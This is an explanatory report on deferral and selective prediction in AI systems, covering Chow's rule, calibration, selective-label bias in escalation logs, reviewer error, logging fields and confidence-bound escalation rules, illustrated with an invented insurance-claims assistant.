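# Retraining a model on the cases it escalated, and what that does to its judgment of when to defer

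## How a model decides to hand a case to a person

Many AI systems answer only the cases they are confident about and pass the rest to a person, or to a stronger and more expensive model. Large platforms moderate content this way, and some customer-support desks handle requests this way. Passing a case on is called *deferring* or *escalating*. *Abstaining* means declining to answer, whether or not anyone else takes the case. When a person answers an escalated case, the organisation has already paid for that answer, so the obvious next step is to train the model on it. The retrained model then escalates some new cases, and the cycle repeats. Each round changes what the model can answer and how readily it defers, though the second change is harder to see from outside.

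This report uses one invented example throughout. An assistant handles 10,000 insurance claims a week. It answers 8,000 itself and gets 95% of them right, which is 7,600 right and 400 wrong. It escalates the other 2,000 to human reviewers. If it had answered those too, it would have gotten 60% of them right, or 1,200, and its accuracy over all 10,000 would have been 88%. A real insurer would have to do some work to find out the 95% and 60% figures.

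*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives the standard definitions of two quantities that describe such a system. *Coverage* is the share of cases that the model answers itself, here 80%. *Selective risk* is the error rate among those cases, here 5%. If the assistant escalates more of the claims it is less sure of, selective risk usually falls, but so does coverage.

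### Where the threshold comes from

Suppose a wrong answer costs the insurer $50, a review costs $10, and the reviewers are always right. Let p be the chance that the assistant's answer to a particular claim is right. Answering then costs (1 − p) × $50 on average, which is less than the cost of a review when p > 0.80. Answering only above this threshold is Chow's rule, named for C. K. Chow's 1970 work on classifiers that may reject a case. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same threshold, 1 − (review cost / error cost), for language-model agents and proves that no other threshold costs as little if the model's probability estimates are accurate.

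If the model answered every case in a week, its errors would cost the insurer $60,000. Having people review every case would cost $100,000. When the model answers 8,000 cases and sends the other 2,000 to people, the total cost is $40,000, half from errors and half from reviews.

The rule applies to each claim separately, though, and a high average can include claims that the assistant should have escalated. The 8,000 answered claims might consist of 7,000 on which the assistant is right 97.5% of the time and 1,000 on which it is right 77.5% of the time, which still averages 95%. But the 1,000 are on the wrong side of the threshold, because answering them costs $11,250 in errors and reviewing them would have cost $10,000. An operator who looks only at the 95% average has no reason to look for them.

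The rule only requires knowing which side of the threshold p falls on. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) illustrates this with the same numbers: once p is known to exceed 0.80, it makes no difference whether it is 0.88 or 0.96. But the rule also requires the costs of both outcomes in the same unit, and an insurer may have no honest dollar figure for a wrongly refused claim. Franc and colleagues therefore compare it with two alternatives. An operator can cap the selective risk ("no more than 5% wrong") and maximise coverage, or fix the coverage ("the reviewers have time for 2,000") and minimise the risk. They prove that all three problems have the same kind of solution, which is to sort the cases by expected loss and answer those with the lowest loss, up to a cut-off.

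Even the $10 price of a review may vary. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) model reviewers with a queue, where each escalation can delay the ones behind it, and the best threshold depends on the backlog as well as the fee. If a long queue one week pushed the effective price of a review from $10 to $15, the claims threshold would drop from 0.80 to 0.70, and escalations would fall that week without any change in the model.

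### A good ranking can carry the wrong numbers

The assistant has a *confidence score* but no access to p. The score is a number computed for each case that is meant to rise with the chance that the answer is right. It can rank cases well, so that right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones. Separately, it can be *calibrated*, so that stated confidence matches accuracy. For example, 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence are right.

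Suppose the assistant scores each of its 8,000 safer claims at 0.99 and each of the other 2,000 at 0.90. These scores rank the two groups correctly but are too high, since the assistant is right on 95% of the safer claims and 60% of the others. With the threshold at 0.80, it now escalates nothing, and the weekly cost returns to $60,000. Moving the threshold to 0.95 would fix this. No threshold would help if the assistant instead scored every claim at 0.88. Those scores would be perfectly calibrated, since 88% of the answers are right, but they would give no help in choosing which claims to escalate.

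Both failures occur in practice. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (Gupta, 2026) tested automatic routing on a public set of 47,837 IT support tickets. GPT-4o-mini, prompted with a few examples, gave a confidence of 1.000 on every ticket and was right on 45.9% of them. Gupta then recalibrated the scores with isotonic regression, which maps scores to observed frequencies without reversing their order. Across eight language-model set-ups, the calibration error fell by 86% to 98%, but the measure of how well the scores separated right answers from wrong ones changed by at most 0.007. GPT-4o-mini's confidence, for example, went from 1.000 on every ticket to 0.480 on every ticket.

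Theory predicts this. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) includes a proof that order-preserving recalibration leaves threshold rules intact, apart from ties. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) measure the gap between a real score and a perfect one, and conclude that this kind of recalibration does little to close it. For the claims assistant, a perfect score would rank all 8,800 claims it gets right ahead of the 1,200 it gets wrong, so there would be no errors at 80% coverage. The assistant's actual error rate at that coverage is 5%. Rabanser and Papernot trace such gaps to several sources, including noise in the answers themselves, a model too weak for the task, and misordered cases. To order cases better, a score has to draw on new information about them.

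Gupta's results also show how far a raw score can be from the actual probability of being right. The costs in that study were in the same five-to-one ratio as in the claims example, so the break-even probability was again 0.80. Yet for a simple word-frequency classifier, the threshold with the lowest cost, chosen on held-back tickets, was a score of 0.60. At that threshold, the classifier routed 70.5% of tickets with 95.0% accuracy and cut costs by 38.1% compared with routing every ticket. A threshold of 0.80 did noticeably worse. Gupta's coverage and accuracy figures imply that the classifier was right on about 88% of tickets scoring between 0.60 and 0.80. The scores understated the classifier's accuracy in this range, so taking them at face value would have sent reviewers many tickets that the classifier could handle.

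Overconfidence has the opposite effect. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that a constant bias in the model's estimates shifts the effective threshold by the same amount. If the claims assistant overstates every probability by ten points, it answers claims that have a true chance of 0.70 of being answered correctly, at an expected cost of $15 each, when a review costs $10. Retraining can introduce such a bias even if nobody changes the threshold.

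### Selective prediction and learning to defer

The methods described so far are all forms of *selective prediction*, which puts a threshold on the model's own confidence. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) sets out the usual procedure, which starts with a trained classifier and a tolerable error rate. It uses a labelled sample to find a selection rule that keeps selective risk below that rate while letting the model answer as many cases as possible. The calculation leaves out the person who receives the remaining cases.

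Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, objected to that and proposed *learning to defer*, where the rule depends on how the model and the expert compare. Their example is a melanoma detector that is poor at recognising non-pigmented tumours. A confidence threshold would send those cases to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the detector should answer anyway. They prove that the older approach is the special case in which the expert's expected loss is the same on every example. Their experiments used simulated decision-makers because real decision data were hard to get.

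Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that when only mistakes count, a model should defer if the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right on that input. The claims example also has to include the price of a review. If reviewers err 5% of the time, a review effectively costs $10 plus 5% of $50, or $12.50, and the threshold drops to 0.75. If reviewers are right on only 55% of some class of water-damage claims and the assistant is right on 60%, escalating one of those claims costs $32.50 on average and answering it costs $20, yet a threshold on confidence alone would escalate them all.

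Mozannar and Sontag also train the classifier and the deferral rule together. In one of their illustrations, the data contain two groups, and the expert is perfect on the larger. A simple classifier trained alone on both groups fits neither. Trained jointly with the deferral rule, it learns the smaller group and leaves the larger to the expert. This matters for retraining because joint training allows the model to be weak on the cases it defers. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (Cortes, Mao and colleagues, 2026) studies the alternative of keeping the predictors fixed and learning only the rule that routes cases among them. That suits large language models, which are expensive to retrain. The rule typically scores each candidate, whether a person or a bigger model, by its error plus a fee.

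In practice, the two traditions are more alike than this suggests. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods drawn from both, each of which ends by comparing a score with a threshold set on held-out data to reach a target coverage. The methods were tested on chest X-rays, where the rarer class made up 3.2% of the training images. When set to defer about 10% of all cases, they deferred between 38% and 48% of the rarer class. Escalated cases used for retraining are therefore likely to have a quite different mix from the traffic they came from.

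Both traditions also usually assume a fixed labelled dataset. Réveillard, Proutiere and colleagues (2025), in *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification*, point this out for learning to defer, and note that selective classification also typically gets its data in batches. Retraining on escalations breaks the assumption. The right answer becomes known only for the cases the model escalated, so the deferral rule determines which cases are available for the next round of training. Retraining also changes the model, while the deferral threshold was set for the previous version. The reviewer's accuracy can change too, depending on the mix of cases. Pesenti and colleagues had 226 people classify galaxy images, and those who got a very lopsided mix were less accurate on its more common class than people who got a balanced one. Saketos and colleagues drop the fixed dataset and learn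 from expert answers as they arrive, but they hold the language model constant and learn only how far to trust each level of its confidence.

### What more examples can and cannot fix

Some of the 2,000 escalated claims are hard because the assistant has seen too few like them. Claims on a new policy form are an example, and training on a few hundred resolved ones would probably be enough. Others are hard because the answer is not in the file. For example, a burst-pipe claim may be covered only if someone was living in the house, which the claim form doesn't record. Two claims with identical files can therefore require opposite decisions. The reviewer finds out which is right by phoning the policyholder. Even after training on ten thousand such claims, the assistant could only estimate how often they are covered.

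Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give the standard account of this difference. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge and can in principle be reduced, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance and can't. Most people are as unsure whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail as they would be about a coin toss, but a dictionary settles only the first question. Two classes that overlap when the model sees one feature may separate cleanly when it sees a second, so "irreducible" means irreducible given this input. Adding a field to a claim form could therefore resolve uncertainty that ten thousand more examples of the old form would not. *Position* (2025), on uncertainty in language-model agents, goes further and argues that the boundary between the two kinds depends on one's definitions and on the class of models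 considered. In practice, an operator needs to know what would remove the uncertainty and how much time and money that would take.

*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses both an expert and which extra information to buy for that expert. A source is worth buying when it is expected to reduce the loss by more than its fee. For the burst pipe, the system might buy an occupancy record.

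The two-way split misses a further case. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) constructs a problem with two regions. All the training data come from the first, where the labels are coin flips. In the second, the label equals a hidden bit that has no effect on the first. More data from the first region never reduces the uncertainty about the second, but one observation from the second removes it. Young therefore distinguishes uncertainty that more of the same data will remove from uncertainty that only data from elsewhere will. If the insurer has never covered electric scooters, for example, another year of car and household claims may not help the model with its first scooter claim. The construction is extreme, but Young shows that even if a fraction of the data does come from the second region, the sample reduces the uncertainty very little until it is large enough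 to contain about one such case. A weekly batch of 2,000 resolved claims will therefore teach the model very little about a kind of claim that turns up once in 50,000.

### Fewer escalations, for one of two reasons

Suppose the insurer retrains the assistant on some weeks of resolved claims, and escalations drop from 2,000 a week to 1,000. The table shows two ways this could have happened. In both, the assistant does exactly as well as before on the original 8,000 claims. In the first, it has learned to handle the 1,000 newly answered claims and gets 95% of them right. In the second, it has stopped deferring on those claims without learning anything about them, and is still right 60% of the time.

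| | Answered | Wrong answers | Selective risk | Review bill | Total weekly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 8,000 | 400 | 5.0% | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| After: more competence | 9,000 | 450 | 5.0% | $10,000 | $32,500 |
| After: less caution | 9,000 | 800 | 8.9% | $10,000 | $50,000 |

The insurer sees the coverage and the review bill, which are the same in the last two rows. Nobody reviews the claims the assistant answered, so the insurer has no data for the columns that differ until customers complain.

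Competence and caution can vary independently. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models, none at today's frontier, on tasks such as loan approval and content moderation. They told each model how accurate a simple predictor was on cases like the one it was given, and recorded how often the model escalated at each level of accuracy. They took the level at which a model escalated half the time as its implicit threshold. This was about 54% for two models and above 91% for four others, with large gaps within a single model family. They then withheld the accuracy figure and used each model's escalation rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. These estimates were largely independent of the thresholds. Mixtral 8x7B, for example, overestimated its accuracy and still escalated heavily. The method fits straight lines to the data, which put two of the thresholds above 100%, so the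 exact figures may be unreliable, but the spread looks too wide to be an artefact of the fitting.

In some systems, fewer escalations do mean more competence. Réveillard and colleagues describe one that stores every query an expert has labelled and answers a new query only if it lies inside the region enclosed by stored queries with the same label. As these regions grow, the system consults the expert less often, and it never gives a wrong answer. This guarantee requires that the experts are always right and that each label occupies a convex region of the space, meaning that any point between two points with the same label also has that label. A neural network retrained on its own escalations has no such guarantee. Young proves that under some kinds of training, disagreement among several copies of a model, a common warning signal, falls to zero while the real uncertainty stays the same.

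Both rows of the table can also be true of one model. Retraining may make the assistant better at *former exceptions*, the kinds of claim it used to escalate and has since trained on, while also making it more willing to answer everything, including *new exceptions* that no training batch has contained. The central question is whether the retrained assistant still judges its limits accurately when new exceptions arrive, for example whether it escalates the first scooter claim.

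## Recording escalations, and what the record leaves out

Each week the insurer's reviewers resolve 2,000 escalated claims, and their answers can be kept in an *escalation log*. If the log also includes the answer the assistant would have given, an analyst can compare the two. But the log leaves out the 8,000 claims that weren't escalated, so an analyst who used only the log would estimate the assistant's accuracy at 60%, when it is 88% over all 10,000 claims.

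The log also lacks the errors that matter most. Counting its unsent answers to escalated claims, the assistant gets 1,200 claims wrong in a week. Reviewers caught 800 of these errors, which are in the log. The other 400 are missing because the assistant scored those claims high enough to answer policyholders without review. Suppose the assistant misreads one exclusion clause and wrongly refuses 50 claims a week, each with a score of 0.97. Unless the same clause also appears in low-scoring claims, no resolved case will contradict the mistake, and retraining on the log will not correct it.

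### Why a longer log does not help

When a model defers, only the cases it escalates come back with a label, which Saketos and colleagues call *selective feedback*. This is a version of the *selective labels* problem, in which a decision determines whether the right answer ever becomes known. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, use bail as an example. A court finds out whether a defendant would reoffend before trial only if a judge releases them, so a model trained on released defendants estimates the risk for the sort of people judges release. The problem affects testing as well as training because, as D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, the evaluation data come from the same decision system that the new model is supposed to improve.

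Collecting more data doesn't remove the bias. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, show that as the sample grows, the error rate measured on labelled cases converges to the error rate for the kind of cases that get labelled, which generally differs from the rate for all cases. The accuracy estimate from the claims log is 60% plus or minus about 2 points after one week, and 60% plus or minus 0.3 points after a year and 104,000 resolved claims.

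The standard correction is to weight each labelled case by one divided by its chance of getting a label. Suppose the threshold was 0.80 in three weeks out of four and 0.70 in the fourth, when the reviewers had a backlog. If the weeks were otherwise alike, a claim scoring between 0.70 and 0.80 had a 75% chance of reaching a reviewer, so each such claim in the log should count as 1.33 claims. The correction doesn't work for claims scoring above 0.80. They had no chance of reaching a reviewer in any week, so the log contains none to weight, and calculating their weight would mean dividing by zero.

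The correction therefore requires every kind of case to have some chance of a label, a condition called *positivity* or *overlap*. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that this condition often fails when people make the decisions. In New Hampshire, for instance, a defendant arrested for murder may be ineligible for bail, so the data may contain no released defendants who were arrested for murder. A fixed deferral threshold breaks the condition by design, because it gives 8,000 of the 10,000 claims no chance of a label.

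In courts, differences between judges can partly make up for missing outcomes. If defendants are assigned to judges more or less at random, someone whom a strict judge detained could have drawn a lenient one, so the lenient judge's cases supply some of the missing outcomes. Chen and colleagues find that even with many judges, they need a strong further assumption to calculate the error rate exactly. Without it, they can only derive upper and lower bounds. The claims assistant applies one rule to everybody, so the insurer can only calculate bounds from the two extreme cases. Accuracy would be 12% if every answered claim were wrong and 92% if every one were right.

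Another approach is to fill in the missing labels. Where experts almost always make the same decision, De-Arteaga and colleagues treat that decision as correct. They tried this on referrals to a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, where the outcome is known only if a call worker sends the case for investigation. In a version with partly simulated labels, a model trained only on investigated referrals did badly on those that call workers had confidently and correctly screened out. Testing the model on investigated referrals did not reveal the problem. Filling in the labels fixed it. In the claims system, though, the confident decisions come from the assistant, so treating them as correct would add 400 errors a week to the training data.

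Retraining on the labelled part alone can also go badly wrong in a single round. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives the example of a lender with two kinds of applicant, all of whom would repay. Nine in ten are of the first kind. The lender's model has one adjustable number, which can't be negative. Raising it increases the second kind's score and lowers the first kind's by the same amount. If every label were available, the best setting would be zero. But if the number starts above zero, the lender accepts only the second kind and sees only them repay, so retraining raises the number to its maximum, as far as possible from the best setting. A larger model could raise one kind's score without lowering the other's, but it would still have no data on the first kind.

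Valdrighi and colleagues propose assuming, for each unlabelled case, the worst label probability within a known range. In a lending simulation, this method came close to retraining with full labels. However, it depends on having a useful range, and with no outside information the range is 0 to 1.

### When someone else asks for the review

So far, the score alone has decided which claims reach a reviewer. The score depends only on the file, so the log is at least a fair sample of the kinds of claim it contains. It stops being a fair sample once customers or staff can also ask for a review, because they know things that are not in the file.

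Suppose 1,000 claims have routine-looking files, but 50 of them have a hidden complication. The policyholders in 40 of those 50 ask for a person, as do 10 of the other 950. The log then contains 50 routine-looking claims, 80% of which are complicated, compared with about 1% of those left out. A model trained on this log would learn to treat a routine-looking file as a warning sign.

Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found what looks like this effect in heart patients. Doctors need an invasive test, catheterisation, to confirm certain kinds of heart disease, and they choose whom to test partly on symptoms and blood results that an electrocardiogram (ECG) does not show. The team trained three models on ECGs from catheterised patients to predict who would need a stent or bypass. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking,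 the models scored 0.740 to 0.770 among tested patients. Untested patients have no such diagnosis, so the team compared the models' predictions for them with major cardiac events within 30 days. On that measure the models scored 0.381 to 0.478, which is below chance.

The change of outcome could explain some of that drop but is unlikely to explain all of it. Models trained on types of heart attack, most of which show up more clearly on an ECG, scored 0.680 to 0.709 against the same 30-day events. A model trained to detect unstable angina, which can occur with a normal ECG, did worst. Among untested patients, 5.7% of the tenth it scored highest had events, compared with 34.3% of the tenth it scored lowest.

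In a simulation of the same mechanism, Schubert and colleagues found that reweighting the tested patients prevented the reversal only when the weights used the hidden information as well as the model's input. An insurer can try this kind of weighting only if someone wrote down why each claim went to a person and what that person knew.

### The mix that reaches reviewers

The chest X-ray results of Pesenti and colleagues showed that the log has a different mix of cases from the traffic, even under a pure threshold. Their three deferral methods differ in how they score a case. *Selective Prediction* uses the probability of the classifier's top answer. *Compare Confidence* adds a second model that predicts the human's errors, and scores each case by the difference between the two models' confidences. *Realizable Surrogate* trains the classifier and the deferral score together.

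On the X-rays, where the task was to spot a collapsed lung, at 90% coverage Selective Prediction deferred 48.3% of the rarer class, Compare Confidence 46% and Realizable Surrogate 38.1%. If that class is as rare in the traffic as in the training images (3.21%), it would make up 12% to 16% of the log, or four to five times its true share. The log would also leave out more than half of the rare cases, because the models answered those themselves.

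In three other datasets, Pesenti and colleagues made one class rarer by removing some of its training examples, then retrained and again deferred about 10% of cases. The table gives that class's share of the deferred cases before and after.

| Dataset | Selective Prediction | Compare Confidence | Realizable Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy images, two classes | 53.2% → 91.2% | 45.9% → 67.4% | 51.3% → 89.7% |
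| Tweets, three classes | 47.4% → 91.9% | 50.2% → 89.8% | 47.2% → 92.5% |
| Everyday photographs, ten classes | 6.8% → 27.3% | 6.5% → 33.0% | 5.6% → 29.9% |

The log overrepresents the rare class partly because deferral is working as intended. A model tends to be weaker on cases it has seen less often, so it escalates more of them, and the log then contains more of the examples it needs. But training on the log as it stands also teaches the model that the rare class is several times more common than it is.

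### The mix also changes the reviewers

An uneven mix of classes also made people less accurate on the more common class. Pesenti and colleagues recruited 300 people online for that experiment and kept the 226 who left the browser tab no more than once. Each participant sorted 150 galaxy images into smooth and non-smooth without feedback, knowing that an AI model had passed the images on. One group saw equal numbers of each class, another saw 90% smooth galaxies, and a third saw 90% non-smooth ones. The images for all three groups came from the same two pools.

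On smooth galaxies, the balanced group was right 72% of the time and the mostly smooth group 62%. On non-smooth galaxies, the balanced group's odds of a right answer were 1.9 times those of the mostly non-smooth group. There were two gains on the rare class, but only one was statistically significant.

When both classes are given equal weight, the gains and losses roughly cancel, and the study found no significant overall effect of the mix. The mix still matters to someone building a log, because reviewers with an unbalanced set mostly see the class they have become worse at. Raw accuracy was 75% in the balanced group and 65% and 66% in the other two, so the balanced group made about 38 errors in every 150 labels, while the others each made more than 50.

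The direction of the effect is surprising because people in airport screening and mammography tend to miss rare targets, which would predict more errors on the rare class. Pesenti and colleagues suspect something closer to a multiple-choice exam, where a student who has answered B five times in a row begins to doubt the sixth B. When participants with a lopsided set changed their answer after a run of identical ones, the change was more likely to be wrong the longer the run had been. The balanced group did not show this pattern. The analysis was exploratory, and the participants were amateurs doing a ten-minute task. A claims reviewer who has seen the same queue for years probably has a better idea of what to expect. Still, Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling reviewers that the mix is uneven, which takes almost no effort.

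### How reviewers' errors spread

The insurer's log records a reviewer's mistake in the same way as a correct answer, and the next version of the assistant trains on it. *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines* (Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi, 2022) was an early study of this arrangement. In its *closed* pipeline, the people who take the deferred cases also supply the training labels. Previous work on training a classifier and a deferral rule together had typically assumed that the true labels were available.

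Their system can send a case to any of several human experts or to the classifier. It pools the answers it gets, treats the result as the truth, and retrains on it. In later decisions, it gives more weight to experts who agreed with the pooled answer and less to those who disagreed.

Suppose 75% of the insurer's reviewers are unreliable on rural claims and the other 25% on urban ones. Each reviewer is right half the time on the claims they are unreliable on and always right on the rest. If the system starts by picking a random reviewer for each claim, it gets 87.5% of urban claims right and 62.5% of rural ones. If a share α of reviewers has the more common weakness, the accuracy gap is α − 0.5. Keswani and colleagues prove that retraining on these labels does not shrink the gap. When the pooled answer to a rural claim is wrong, the system reduces the weight of the reviewers who were right,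 and the classifier learns the wrong answer too.

Their remedy is to start with some prior knowledge of what each expert is good at, such as which dialect a content moderator speaks. In one artificial task with two experts, treating both as equally suited to every case gave 60% accuracy. A weak initial preference for the right expert, 0.6 against 0.4, raised this to 92% in the run they describe. In a second test, on offensive tweets with 40 moderators, the gain over a randomly chosen committee was much smaller, from 79% to 82% or 83%. All the experts in both tests were simulated, so the size of the effect in a real team is hard to know.

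### What to store with each case

Several of these problems become visible, and some become correctable, if the log holds more than the claim and the reviewer's answer.

| What to store | Why |
|---|---|
| The input as the model saw it, and the model's own answer | Shows whether the review changed anything, and what the model would have gotten wrong |
| Confidence score | Shows how accurate the model is at each level of confidence |
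| Model version | A score of 0.78 may mean something different after retraining |
| Deferral threshold in force | Determines which claims could have reached a reviewer that week |
| Reason for escalation | Separates low scores from customer requests, staff overrides and spot checks |
| Information the reviewer used | Shows whether the answer was in the file or came from a phone call |
| Reviewer's identity, and any second opinion | Exposes individual weaknesses and cases on which reviewers disagree |

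The same technical fields are worth keeping for the 8,000 answered claims, so that a later random audit can use them. The record of what the reviewer used also matters for training, because the answer may not be in the file, as with the burst-pipe claims.

*A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the evaluation of deferral depends on storing the model's own answer. If the insurer has that answer for each escalated claim, it can measure what deferral achieves by subtracting the model's accuracy on those claims from the reviewers' accuracy. With perfect reviewers, accuracy on the 2,000 escalated claims rises from 60% to 100%, a gain of 40 points. The more usual method compares the whole system with the model working alone and gives a gain of only 8 points (from 88% to 96%), because it spreads the gain over claims that nobody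 escalated.

Researchers can also measure the gain separately for each group. For one deferral method on chest X-rays, Palomba and colleagues found that deferring raised accuracy on male patients' deferred images by up to 26 points, but found no statistically clear gain for female patients.

If the model's answers on deferred cases are missing, the insurer can still use the score and the threshold to compare cases just above and just below the threshold. This estimates the effect of deferral only at that point, and on the real datasets that Palomba and colleagues tested, most such estimates could not be distinguished from zero. Both methods also need a correct answer from a source other than the reviewer, because a reviewer graded against their own answers always scores 100%. Later outcomes, such as successful appeals, would give the insurer a partial check.

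Reviewer identity matters because most organisations can't afford to have several people judge every case. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, observe that company records often hold one expert's decision per case, and that cases are rarely assigned at random. For example, the night shift may get different calls than the day shift does. Their method trains a model to predict the experts' decisions. If a confident prediction rests on the past decisions of many experts rather than only a few, they infer that the experts would agree. This check requires knowing who made each decision. They also warn that experts may agree because they share a bias, and no one can rule that out from a log of their decisions.

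It can also make sense to store two answers, one for the customer and one for training. UiPath, an automation company, separates them in Communications Mining, a product that sorts incoming messages. When the model's confidence is too low, a person corrects the labels so that processing can continue. The correction does not enter the training data. Instead, the software marks the message as an exception, and a model trainer labels it properly later. According to the documentation, this protects the training data from incomplete or biased labels. However, someone has to read the message a second time.

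### A support desk that records more than the answer

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-in-the-Loop*, describe a customer-support system at Airbnb that collects much of this detail during ordinary work. A language model retrieves help documents and drafts two replies for each message, and a human agent decides what to send. The agent also records four things:

- which of the two drafts is better, and by how much
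- whether they used it, and why
- whether the retrieved documents were relevant
- what information was missing

In the pilot, 40 agents annotated more than 5,000 cases, about 11 a day each. The time needed to update the models fell from three months to weeks.

Zhao and colleagues compared the original models with two retrained sets. One set was retrained on annotations made the older way, after the fact in spreadsheets and a labelling tool, and the other on the live annotations.

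| Measure | Original | Retrained on offline annotations | Retrained on live annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents found in the top 75 | 63.4% | 67.0% | 70.8% |
| Relevant documents among the top 8 | 35.7% | 39.4% | 41.0% |
| Helpfulness score | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Correctness score | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

About half or more of each improvement came from retraining on annotations of either kind, and the rest from collecting them live. Agents also adopted the drafts 4.5% more often than before.

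In a separate test on about 2,000 cases, checkers agreed with 76.5% of the notes on missing information when agents made them during the conversation, and with 63.9% when agents made them afterwards. The delay made almost no difference for the other three annotations. An insurer that wants to know what a reviewer learned by phone should therefore ask before the reviewer closes the claim.

The notes agents left sometimes contradicted what the agents did. Some agents said they preferred one draft but sent the other, or marked a policy as irrelevant after relying on it. Zhao and colleagues used a language model to filter out doubtful annotations. The filter removed 14.3% of the examples for the retrieval models and 34.5% of those for the model that writes replies. On the same batch of data, retrieval found 70.8% of the relevant documents with the filter and 67.0% without it.

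Recording which drafts agents used, as well as which they preferred, helped improve the model's citations. Training on strong preferences alone raised helpfulness from 0.694 to 0.766 but lowered the score for citing the right documents from 0.123 to 0.109. Training only on preferred drafts that agents had also used raised helpfulness less, to 0.718, but raised the citation score to 0.137.

The pilot was short and covered only English-language support. Unlike an escalation log, it included every case in the agents' channel, even those where the draft was fine, so which cases got a label did not depend on the model's confidence. If the insurer adopted the same four annotations for escalated claims only, it would learn far more about those 2,000 claims but still nothing about the 8,000 that the assistant answered.

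## Checking cases the model did not escalate

The 8,000 claims that no reviewer sees can affect which claims the insurer escalates, as well as its accuracy figures. If the insurer also uses its escalation log to decide which claims still need a reviewer, a run of lucky results can lead it to stop escalating a whole class of claims. The log then receives no more cases of that class, so the insurer gets no new evidence from it for reversing the decision.

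### How a lucky run ends escalation

Suppose the insurer groups claims by confidence score and estimates the assistant's accuracy at each level from the resolved cases. The assistant answers claims at a level if the estimate is above 80%, the break-even point, and escalates them otherwise. One level receives 200 claims a week, of which the assistant would get 70% right. Answering one of these claims costs $15 on average and reviewing it costs $10, so the assistant should escalate them all. Escalation can still stop, as follows:

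1. Reviewers resolve the first ten claims at this level. By luck, the assistant's own answer was right on nine of them. The chance of nine or ten right is about 15%.
2. The estimated accuracy is now 90%, so the assistant starts answering these claims itself.
3. Reviewers see no more claims from this level, and the log gains no more labels for it.
4. The estimate stays at 90%. The insurer loses $5 a claim, or $1,000 a week, for as long as the rule is in force.

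The 15% applies only to the tenth label. If the estimate is still low at that point, a single drift above 80% after any later label would be enough.

The opposite mistake doesn't last. Suppose the assistant is right 90% of the time at some level but got only seven of the first ten cases right. The estimate is 70%, so the assistant keeps escalating, at an unnecessary cost of $5 a claim. But each escalation brings a label. If the assistant gets nine of the next ten right, the estimate reaches 80% and will probably pass the threshold soon afterwards. The mistake costs perhaps $100. Selective feedback therefore corrects excess caution but not excess confidence, which causes most of the errors that remain over many levels and weeks. These errors look like progress on a dashboard because they raise coverage and lower the review bill.

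This asymmetry depends on the model getting no feedback when it answers. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) instead assumes bandit feedback, which means that a model that answers a case finds out whether it was right, but not what the right answer was. With that feedback, three errors in every ten answers would soon show up at the 70% level, and the model would start escalating again. A coding assistant whose work has to pass automatic tests gets nearly this kind of feedback. The insurer doesn't, because its only feedback on answered claims is complaints. A policyholder who was wrongly refused may appeal, but one who was overpaid probably won't.

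### Escalating until the evidence is strong

Saketos and colleagues study the problem in a setting where queries arrive one at a time. A language model answers each query 20 times. The system takes the most common answer and uses the share of the 20 that agree with it as a confidence score. It then uses this score and the length of the expert queue to decide whether to send the answer or add the query to the queue. The experts are always right. In the main experiments, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for an escalation, and 0.03 per round for each waiting query. With these penalties, escalation is never worthwhile at confidence levels where the model's accuracy is above about 69%.

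Each rule's score is its *regret*, the extra loss it accumulates compared with the best possible rule, one given the model's true accuracy at every confidence level from the start. A regret of 100 is as bad as 100 wrong answers.

Their remedy for the lucky run is to replace the estimated accuracy with a *lower confidence bound*, roughly the lowest accuracy that is still plausible given the labels so far. The system escalates while this bound is below the threshold. With no labels the bound is zero, so a new level starts out escalated, unless the queue is too long. If n labels give an observed accuracy of a, the bound is the smallest value b for which

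n × [a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b))] ≤ ln T + ln ln T,

where T is the number of queries the system expects to handle. The expression in square brackets measures how poorly a true accuracy of b would explain an observed accuracy of a.

For the insurer, T might be 100,000 claims, or ten weeks' worth. Nine right answers out of ten then give a bound of about 0.15, far below the threshold of 0.80. Even with no wrong answers, the assistant would need 63 right answers before it stopped escalating, which is almost impossible at a level where it is right 70% of the time.

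The price of this protection is that the assistant keeps escalating claims it could answer. Leaving queues aside, the formula gives these figures for a level with 200 claims a week:

| Accuracy at this level | Labels needed to stop escalating | Time to collect them | Unnecessary cost per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 150 | under a week | $7.50 |
| 90% | 380 | 2 weeks | $5.00 |
| 85% | 1,670 | 8 weeks | $2.50 |
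| 82% | 10,900 | about a year | $1.00 |

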